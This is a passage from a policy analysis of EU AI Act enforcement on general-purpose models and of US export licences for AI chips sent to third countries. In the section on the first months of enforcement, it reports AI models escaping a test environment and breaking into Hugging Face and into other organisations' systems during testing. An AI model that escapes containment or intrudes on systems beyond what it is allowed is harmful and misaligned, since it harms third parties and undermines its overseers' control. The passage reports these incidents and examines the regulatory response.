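The Act's duties fall on a model's provider, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as the organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The duties apply whatever the provider's nationality, and whether it supplies the model as a download, a cloud service or an app. A foreign provider has to appoint a representative in the EU before putting a model on the market there. PPC Land reports that if a developer's model reaches the EU inside another company's product, the developer remains responsible for the model unless it has explicitly excluded the EU market.

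The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. These rules depend partly on how much computation went into training, which the Act measures in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. The provider must document how it built the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training content. Free and open-source models may be exempt from the documentation duties and from the need for a representative.

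Stricter duties begin at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach that total in about 12 days. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold matches the most advanced ones and therefore poses "systemic risk", such as serious harm to public health or security across the EU. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities are equivalent.

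The provider of such a model must test it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the machines that hold it. Open-source models are not exempt. An American company with European customers may therefore be accountable to EU regulators for the security of a data centre in Texas.

Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. The Commission promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and said it would focus its enforcement on whether they keep to the Code.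 A company that does not sign is still bound by the legal duties and has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

### Powers and penalties

The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through outside experts. For an evaluation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request the source code, the model's weights and the same access as the company's own employees. The Commission can also require the company to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do.

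The strongest power is in Article 93 of the amended AI Act, which lets the European Commission "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Despite the wording, the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. In urgent cases, it can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company that earns €40 billion a year, a fifth of it in Europe, could be fined up to €1.2 billion, and would lose €8 billion in sales every year if it were excluded from the EU. Exclusion is the greater threat, but the Commission has more reason to hesitate over it because it would also take the model away from Europeans who use it.

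The Commission has legal authority over models that it cannot physically reach. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 let AI Office inspectors enter business premises when they investigate products that a company has built on its own model, but only premises in the EU. The Commission depends on the developer for access to a model held in California. Recalling a model with open weights may be close to impossible, since anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep running it.

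### What applies in December 2026

Those amendments, often called the digital omnibus, also changed the timetable. The Commission proposed them in November 2025, and the EU adopted them as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The main delay applies to "high-risk" systems, meaning AI used in sensitive settings such as hiring, or as a safety component in products such as medical devices.

| Rules | Original start | Position in December 2026 |
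|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses of AI | February 2025 | In force, with a ban on generating non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material added on 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | In force, and enforceable since 2 August 2026; models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| Labels for chatbots and AI-generated content | August 2026 | In force; the extra time for older systems to add machine-readable marks ended on 2 December 2026 |
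| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The omnibus left the duties on frontier models in place. It also extended the AI Office's exclusive authority over products built on general-purpose models to cases where one company made the model and another in the same group made the product.

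### The first months of enforcement

Before August 2026 the AI Office relied on informal contacts. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the Office's approach in that period as very cooperative. He dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

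Some of the requests covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor joined the AI Office's informal talks. Compliance was patchy a year after the duties began, although some of these companies may offer only older models, which do not have to comply until 2027.

The Commission then faced a harder case after a series of accidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reported that its model Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. A testing partner had mistakenly given Claude real internet access, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On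 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, publicly raised the possibility of recalling models "in extreme cases". The Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. The commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A duty to report incidents is of limited use if the company has not noticed them. The Commission is also building secure test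 environments to examine models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

The companies' answers arrived on 24 November. In early December, Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its powers, it had not fined anyone under the rules for general-purpose models.

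A legal dispute could narrow those powers. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers models on the market but not those still in testing. A Commission official told journalists that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing but would apply them once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). A court may have to decide. If the lawyers are right, the EU could do little about accidents that happen before a company releases its model, as these did.

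Staffing is another limit. In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 employees, with 34 on its compliance team and 38 on its safety team (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission had asked for 38 more employees, subject to the 2027 budget. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030.

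### The Brussels effect on companies

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to shape rules and products worldwide through the pull of its market. The effect is de facto when companies apply EU standards to products they sell elsewhere, and de jure when other governments adopt laws like the EU's.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, forecast how far the AI Act, then only a proposal, would have either effect. They expected a de facto effect where five conditions held:

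- The EU market is large, and multinational companies serve much of it.
- EU rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- The EU has the expertise to write and enforce them well.
- Customers keep buying even if compliance makes the product somewhat dearer or worse.
- Keeping separate versions for Europe and the rest of the world is expensive.

The last condition depends on which of two costs is larger. Suppose a company has built a version of its model that meets EU rules. Maintaining a second version for other countries would cost €50 million, while selling the EU version everywhere would cost €20 million in extra work and lost sales. The company will sell the EU version everywhere. If doing so cost €80 million instead, it would maintain two versions.

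Siegmann and Anderljung were most confident in their forecast for high-risk systems, particularly those of large US technology companies. They singled out medical devices and some systems for managing workers. That part is still untested because the omnibus has postponed the rules. They were more tentative about the models now called general-purpose, which the original proposal did not class as high-risk. But they saw that developers might build EU requirements into these models by default.

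Safety and security measures adopted for the European market are likely to reach customers elsewhere, because a developer trains a frontier model once, at great expense, and sells it around the world. If the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities or improves the security around its weights, customers everywhere benefit. Securing only the European copy would make little sense. Labels on AI-generated pictures are easier to limit to one market, since a company can switch them on in France and off in Brazil.

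Most of the leading Western developers accepted the Code. Euronews (2025) counted about 26 companies among the first to sign, and the Commission's list has since named Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among 21 full signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest of the Code for "overreach", according to TechInformed. No Chinese company was on the initial list, and none of the leading Chinese developers has joined since. Meta refused to sign any of it, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, as TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* reported.

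These signatures are weak evidence that the EU changed anyone's conduct. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published safety frameworks by mid-2024, more than a year before the Code. Downs and colleagues' point about treaties also applies to companies, since those that sign tend to be those that find the terms easy to meet. The Act has probably had more effect on reporting and documentation, where developers now have to answer a regulator's questions by a deadline. It is much harder to tell whether the Act has made any model safer.

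Some companies have kept products out of Europe instead. Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features there until 2025, and Meta's 2024 licence for its Llama 3.2 models withheld the versions that handle images from developers based in the EU. Both decisions came before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, and Meta complained chiefly about data protection. The AI Act therefore did not cause these decisions, but they show that a company can tolerate treating Europe separately, at least for a while, which weakens the case for a strong de facto effect.

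### Governments at home and abroad

The EU can bar American companies from its market, but the AI Act places no obligations on the US government. The Act could influence federal policy only indirectly, if companies that already follow EU rules asked for matching rules at home. Siegmann and Anderljung expected EU-style law to spread more readily to China than to the United States, and they were right to expect little from the US federal government, which has not adopted anything like the Act. California did pass a law in 2025 that requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, much as the Code does. But its legislators had been debating such bills since early 2024 and had their own concerns about the technology.

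South Korea is the most prominent example of the de jure effect. Its AI Basic Act passed in December 2024 and took effect in January 2026. Like the EU law, it puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI, requires labels on generated content, and makes large foreign providers name a local representative. But the compute threshold for its safety duties is 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European one. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Vietnam passed an AI law in December 2025 that also sorts systems by risk and puts the heaviest duties on the riskiest.

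Besides pressure from companies that already comply, Siegmann and Anderljung list other ways in which EU law can spread. Governments may think it a good model, and the EU may promote it in international negotiations or reward its adoption in trade deals. South Korea and Vietnam seem mostly to have borrowed a convenient model. The EU did not make market access depend on either country's law, and a Korean company selling in Europe must follow the AI Act regardless of Korean law. These states would have lost very little by refusing to copy EU law, so the EU influenced their drafting without binding them in the sense used here. South Korea's light penalties suggest that its government copied only the parts it liked.

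Technical standards may give the EU more lasting influence. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, distinguish the few states where companies develop the leading models from the many where businesses only deploy them. They doubt that most deployer states can regulate foreign developers on their own, and propose that these states form coalitions in the bodies that write international standards, where each country usually has one vote. The AI Act presumes that a company complies if it follows recognised standards, so whoever writes the standards in effect writes part of the law. This strategy's weakness showed in 2025, when the standards for high-risk AI were not ready in time.

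### American pressure and the postponed rules

The US government has strongly objected to the EU's digital rules. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs, and export restrictions on American chips, against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered discriminatory. In November his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked relief from steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act in July 2026, Trump said the EU would pay "a very big price".

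In the compliance formula, Europe's yearly loss from a real cut-off from American AI would be large and would last for years. McNeil (2026) observes in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that Europe relies heavily on American software companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and is a distant third in AI behind the United States and China. Mistral, a French company, makes capable models, so Europe would still have some if American ones disappeared. But Mistral also needs chips, and Europe buys most of its AI chips from American designers.

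The United States is much less likely to carry out such a threat. A cut-off would deprive American companies of some of their best customers. In a joint statement with Washington in August 2025, the EU said it planned to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. The EU could also retaliate against American services, and the Netherlands controls exports of ASML's chipmaking machines. Tariffs are a more believable threat than a chip embargo, because Trump has used them often and they bring in revenue.

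This pressure may have caused the EU to postpone its high-risk rules. The timing is consistent with that: a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause in July 2025, Trump then made his threat about chips, and the Commission proposed a pause in November. Delay also suited the large US technology companies whose high-risk products Siegmann and Anderljung had expected the Act to affect most. The reasons given in the preamble to the law that postponed the rules cannot settle the question, because the EU would hardly have admitted there that it had given way to a foreign government.

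But events in the same months also support a domestic explanation. Forty large businesses had backed a petition to "stop the clock" on the Act. In September 2025 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank whom the Commission had asked to study Europe's weak competitiveness, called for a pause on the high-risk rules. The official reason was also true. Standards and national authorities were late, and a company cannot easily certify a product against an unfinished standard.

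The content of the omnibus favours the domestic explanation. It left untouched the duties on general-purpose models, which apply to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. That would be odd if the EU had mainly wanted to placate Washington. The omnibus also moved industrial machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime and under separate machinery rules, which helps European manufacturers far more than Californian software companies. The EU also fined Google in the month it adopted the omnibus. By September Google had changed its search results to stop favouring its own services, etailment reports.

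The postponement therefore looks mostly like Europe's own choice, made easier by American pressure. The threats probably strengthened ministers and companies who already wanted a delay. There is little sign that the threats overcame a majority determined to keep the original dates.

American influence may be stronger over enforcement, where a regulator can hold back without announcing it. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The Commission has so far moved in small steps, and the companies it is questioning are central to Trump's ambitions for American AI. But a small office with new powers and an unsettled legal question would probably be cautious anyway. If the investigations slip to January, that will be weak evidence of American influence, since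 the companies replied only in late November. Stronger evidence will come from what the Commission does if it finds a breach, especially whether it is willing to restrict an American model that European businesses use every day.

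## US licences for AI chips sent to third countries

The EU's rules apply when a company sells a model, whereas the United States sets conditions earlier in the supply chain, on the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, can require anyone shipping an advanced AI chip to Malaysia or Brazil to get a licence, even if the chip was made in Taiwan and never enters the United States. Its authority over foreign-made chips comes from the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment.

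BIS has twice tried to use this power to govern computing capacity in third countries, those that are neither the chips' origin nor the adversary Washington wants to keep them from. It abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 before anyone had to comply. The rule's successor, which covers remote access to chips, has been in force since 19 November 2026.

### Tiers and caps in the Diffusion Rule

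The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* a week before the Biden administration left office. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Companies based in the United States and 18 close partners, such as Japan, Britain and Germany, could buy advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could get practically none. Most countries were in the middle tier, including India, Israel, Switzerland, Poland and all five countries that BIS would single out in 2026.

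For countries in the middle tier, the rule capped the computing power that ordinary licences could supply. It measured this in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when BIS wrote the rule, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The cap for each middle-tier country was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, which works out as

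790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100 chips.

The same division makes the limits in the two rules comparable.

| Limit | TPP | Equivalent in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule: purchases by one customer in a year without a licence | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
| Diffusion Rule: cap for a middle-tier country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | about 49,900 |
| Diffusion Rule: cap for a country whose government aligned its controls | 1,580 million | about 99,800 |
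| Remote-access rule: computing power that a data centre may provide to Chinese and other listed companies without a licence | 12 million | about 758 |

Because the cap for middle-tier countries was set in total processing performance (TPP), it allowed fewer chips as chips got faster. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so a middle-tier country could have imported only about 22,000 of them.

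Large data-centre companies could avoid the caps by earning a trusted status. A company based in the top tier could apply to become a "universal validated end user" and then build in many countries under one authorisation. In return, it had to meet security standards. The regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, also barred it from placing more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside top-tier countries and required 60 days' notice before it moved chips from one country to another. Companies based in the middle tier could apply for a "national" version, which came with a separate allocation much larger than the ordinary country cap. A notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, listed the codes for reporting shipments to each kind of trusted user.

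The doubled cap was the part of the rule aimed most directly at governments. A middle-tier country could raise its cap from roughly 50,000 chips to 100,000 by signing an arrangement with Washington that aligned its export controls, technology security and clean-energy policy with American ones. In effect, the United States was offering access to more chips in exchange for changes to another country's laws. A government that planned to build less than its existing cap allowed would have gained nothing by accepting.

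The rule also restricted exports of model weights. It covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and exempted open-weight models. BIS extended the control to some models that foreign developers trained on American chips. A developer in a middle-tier country could have needed US permission to send its own model to a customer in a neighbouring country. No other licence condition has reached so far into what other countries do with AI, but it controlled where a model could be sent, not how it was built.

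### Why it bound nobody

BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) notes that the basic security duties for trusted data centres would have started in January 2026. On the day of the announcement, two European commissioners complained that the rule split the EU, since several member states, including Poland, were in the middle tier. Nvidia attacked the rule, and Microsoft argued that customers in the middle tier would turn to Chinese suppliers. The delay also gave the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) time to file formal comments in April.

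On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS said that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to the second tier. Under the new position, according to Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related To Artificial Intelligence* (2025), licences would still be necessary for most Gulf states but not for countries such as India and Malaysia. BIS did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026, 18 months after the announcement.

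The Diffusion Rule would have imposed a large loss on any country that wanted a big data-centre industry, so weak dependence on US chips does little to explain its failure. The chance of enforcement in the compliance formula fell to zero because the rule's conditions hurt US companies and friendly countries, which had more influence in Washington than most middle-tier countries. Some governments might still have changed their policies to suit the United States in the four months before the deadline, but the visible effort went into lobbying for a better tier.

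### Chips that China could rent but not buy

The repeal of the caps left an older gap open. Since 2023 BIS had required a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going. But it was unclear whether this requirement covered chips bought by a Malaysian data centre that rented their computing power to a Chinese company over the internet. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top importers of AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest.

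BIS warned companies about this business when it dropped the Diffusion Rule. Its guidance, summarised in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), treated training AI models for Chinese companies as a red flag that the work might serve weapons programmes or military intelligence. A red flag requires a seller to ask questions but is not a ban, and the trade continued.

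In November 2026, a scandal over Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, made the gap hard to ignore. Megaspeed bought Nvidia chips through subsidiaries in the region, and *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports allegations that it funnelled more than $7.5 billion worth of them to Chinese firms. The company denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with US inspections. Physical smuggling and remote rental are both forms of diversion, but until that month remote rental was widely thought to be legal.

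### The worldwide licence for data centres

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on the day of its publication, 19 November. Its broadest control applies in every foreign country. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a licence if they know that the chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of the 22 countries under US arms embargoes, which include China, Russia and Iran. The conversion is

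12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100 chips,

or about 334 of the newer B200s. This is small by the standards of frontier AI. If each of the 758 chips ran without pause at 10^15 operations per second, they would need about five months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and real training runs are less efficient. A Chinese developer could therefore still rent enough for research or a modest commercial service, but hardly enough to compete at the frontier.

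The total covers "linked" data centres, which share computing tasks as one system, so operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the work among buildings. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the rule to mean that BIS adds together the access that all the listed companies receive. If a data centre rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies, each company gets 6.3 million TPP, well under the threshold. But together they get 12.7 million, so a supplier who knew this would need a licence to send the data centre more chips.

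An exporter must also obtain evidence that the data centre checks whether any of its tenants are owned or controlled, directly or through other companies, by people or businesses in the listed countries. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. The checks extend to the tenants' work. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the control also covers a data centre whose non-Chinese customer trains or supplies AI models for a Chinese company.

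A change of tenant can trigger the licence requirement long after the chips are delivered. If a data centre in Jakarta buys chips for Indonesian customers and then rents them above the threshold to a Chinese company, BIS treats the switch as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence for it. Data centres that provided such services before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews all these applications case by case.

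The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products in an online shop or videos in a social media feed. A Chinese retailer can rent as many chips as it likes for that purpose alone, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The retailer cannot use them to generate new text or images.

### Licences for five countries

A separate control applies to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Anyone shipping advanced AI chips to these five countries needs a licence, regardless of who will use the chips or why. The Commerce Department can add countries to the list after consulting the State Department or the White House. The United Arab Emirates has its own terms.

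Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this control as long as the supplier sends BIS a monthly report on each shipment. Microsoft can therefore fill a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor without waiting for a licence, while a Malaysian telephone company building next door has to apply for one. The exemption does not cover the worldwide control on renting to Chinese companies, which still applies to Microsoft.

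BIS also uses the licences to put pressure on governments. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), officials reviewing an application will consider how effective the destination's export controls are and how well its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement. A Thai company's chances of getting a licence therefore depend partly on the Thai customs service. The Diffusion Rule had offered a larger cap to governments that aligned their controls. Its successor has no fixed reward, so a government cannot tell in advance how much passing a new law would help its companies.

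For governments that "tolerate evasion", BIS lists consequences beyond slow licences: import restrictions, new licence requirements, a lower standing in the US export control system and penalties for the foreign companies involved. Import restrictions would hit industries that have nothing to do with AI. A Thai exporter of car parts, for example, could lose sales in America because a data centre outside Bangkok had rented chips to the wrong tenant. The phrase "tolerate evasion" also gives BIS a great deal of discretion, since a government may be unwilling to allow evasion but have too few inspectors to stop it.

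A less publicised part of the rule closes another route to computing power, which is to design advanced chips and pay a foreign factory to make them. Factories now have fewer ways to treat such chips as uncontrolled if the designer comes from China, certain other countries or one of the five. The change also affects designers the rule was not aimed at. Holland & Knight note that Israeli designers cannot qualify as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually.

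### Can BIS enforce it?

The rule's legal basis is disputable. BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It then supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over such services. The bill has not become law, and the law firm WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has the power to impose every part of the rule without it.

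BIS has also reinterpreted its 2023 controls. It now maintains that they always required a licence where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it invites companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. The National Law Review's article mocks the idea that the ban had existed all along without anyone noticing, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such assertions contestable. Some in the industry seem to have anticipated the 50 percent threshold, however. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Nvidia had earlier told its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49 percent of new business.

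A data centre operator in Malaysia might win an argument in a US court about chips it already owns, but it would still have to buy the next generation from suppliers who don't want trouble with BIS. The warning of "future export restrictions" therefore puts pressure on the operator even if the legal theory behind the warning is weak.

In 2025 BIS had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of about $190 million to cover every kind of sensitive export, from machine tools to missile parts. It reportedly had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. With so few staff, it cannot check the tenant lists of thousands of data centres. The rule therefore makes chip sellers do much of the checking and counts unanswered questions against the buyer. FATF's lists similarly rely on banks that fear their own regulators. Like the banks, some sellers will probably refuse more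 business than the rule requires, because dropping a data centre with several Chinese tenants is cheaper than investigating it.

A data centre landlord who provides only the building, power and cooling may not know who ultimately uses the machines inside. Shell companies can hide a Chinese parent company, and a tenant can resell its computing power. A seller who relies on the data centre's own paperwork will catch careless operators more often than dishonest ones.

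Washington's commitment is also unclear. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale take this unusual wording as a sign that the government was divided. An agency may be less eager to enforce a rule written elsewhere. The rule is also only interim, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, a month before the deadline for existing services.

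### How the five governments responded

None of the Southeast Asian governments on the list defied the rule, but they differed in how much they offered.

Two Singapore ministries defended the country's reputation in a joint statement, saying that they did not condone companies using their ties to Singapore to get round other countries' laws. But Singapore's ministers said in 2025 that it had no legal duty to enforce other states' unilateral export controls. Its police have instead investigated whether buyers of AI servers made false declarations, which is an offence under Singapore law. The Ministry of Home Affairs complained that US investigators had done little to help despite repeated requests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reported that within two days of the announcement,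 the two countries had agreed to work on arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology. Singapore was thus seeking better terms for its companies without changing its legal position.

Malaysia went furthest. On 18 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to comply with the US rule and promised to inform all 117 approved projects of the requirements once Washington had clarified them (CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*). By 24 November the government was also preparing an advisory for operators about companies the United States had blacklisted, according to Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026).

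Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. Johari announced the plan on 12 November, several days before BIS released the text of the US rule, so the rule alone doesn't explain it. Malaysia already wanted better control of its power supply, and under the same plans operators would have to pay for electricity they reserve but don't use. American pressure probably mattered too, because the disclosure will cover only chips subject to US export controls, as The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports. A government interested mainly in electricity would want to know about every chip. The most likely cause is therefore the Megaspeed scandal and the expectation of US action, with the rule itself adding urgency.

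Little of the disclosure has happened so far. The trade ministry has no details from operators about their Chinese customers, and the government expects to present a data centre bill to parliament in 2027. The American deadline may well pass before Malaysia has a law that would help in meeting it. Chips are also difficult to count, because a facility's power consumption gives only a rough idea of how many it contains.

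**Thailand** said it had prepared for the rule. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country did not want to be a transshipment hub and would examine companies more closely, especially data centres. **Indonesia** said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about the likely effects. Earlier in 2026, after a request from the FBI, Indonesian officials had already raided Megaspeed's local office and found server racks with no chips in them. The raid was a change in conduct at American request, but the request came through police channels and did not depend on the new licences.

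Thailand and Indonesia have weaker export control laws than their neighbours. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* cites Maria Monica Wihardja, an economist at a Singapore research institute, who says that Thailand has not fully implemented its export control framework and that Indonesia relies on scattered customs and trade laws. A dedicated Indonesian export control law passed in the next year or two would be stronger evidence of binding power than any of the November statements.

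**Brazil** has less existing business to give up than Johor because its data centre industry never depended as much on Chinese tenants. TikTok, whose parent ByteDance is Chinese, did choose the north-eastern state of Ceará for a very large data centre. But most of the reported cases in which chips or computing power reached Chinese companies over the past two years passed through Southeast Asia.

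### What refusal would cost

The investment at stake is largest in Malaysia, which attracted nearly $100 billion for data centres from 2021 onwards. Data centres and cloud computing brought in RM123.5 billion (roughly $30 billion) in the first nine months of 2026 alone, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). But CNA cites United Nations figures that put Thailand ahead in the first three quarters of 2025, with $9 billion against Malaysia's $4 billion. The sources evidently count different things, perhaps approved projects in one case and announced foreign projects in the other, so the figures are a better guide to the industry's size than to which country leads it.

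Delaying a licence can do much of the same harm as refusing it. Lenders want to know when the chips will arrive, because a data centre earns no revenue without them. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies in Singapore, told CNA that he expected months-long delays for new projects with Chinese links. Some Malaysian deals had stalled even before BIS issued the rule.

The loss would fall mostly on the business of hosting computers. Companies in all five countries can still use AI through American cloud providers, so a bank in Kuala Lumpur might not notice any change. A government would therefore lose little if it values AI mainly as a tool for its economy, but a great deal if it wants to own its computing power or earn money by hosting other people's computers.

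Chinese chips are the natural substitute for American ones, but the United States has made them risky to buy. In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US export controls, because the chips were probably made with US technology. A Malaysian company that replaced Nvidia's chips with Huawei's might then lose all its American suppliers. As long as buyers believe the warning, a country that lost access to US chips would need longer to replace them. If some buyers ignored it without consequences, others would find it easier to leave the US licensing regime.

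The pressure on operators depends heavily on who their tenants are. Suppose a data centre company earns $200 million a year, including $40 million from Chinese tenants, and that a US blacklisting would drive away all its other customers. If it drops the Chinese tenants, it loses $40 million a year. If it keeps them, it risks losing the other $160 million, so it should drop them if it thinks the chance of punishment is above one in four (40 ÷ 160). A company that earns 70 percent of the same revenue from Chinese tenants would lose $140 million by dropping them and protect only $60 million. It would keep them even if punishment were certain, at least while its existing chips remained useful. The rule should therefore be most effective against operators with a mix of customers, and least effective against the operators that worry US officials most, those that exist to serve Chinese companies.

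Governments give up little by telling operators to obey US rules, because the operators already face American penalties. They would concede more by turning away Chinese investors or tenants as a matter of national policy, and none of the four Southeast Asian governments has said it will. They have tried to stay neutral between the United States and China and to welcome data centres from both.

Malaysia's experience also gives other governments a reason to doubt that cooperation will protect them. In July 2025 it introduced its own controls on the export and transit of American AI chips (The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026)), and it later promised in a trade agreement to follow US export controls. BIS still put it on the list of five. One possible defence of the decision is that Malaysia didn't enforce its controls well, and Johari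 has said that some tenants imported chips and later re-exported them. Still, if a country can lose easy access after making such commitments, its neighbours have less reason to make them. The outcome of Singapore's talks on trusted access will show them whether cooperation brings any advantage.

### The choices that the licences affect

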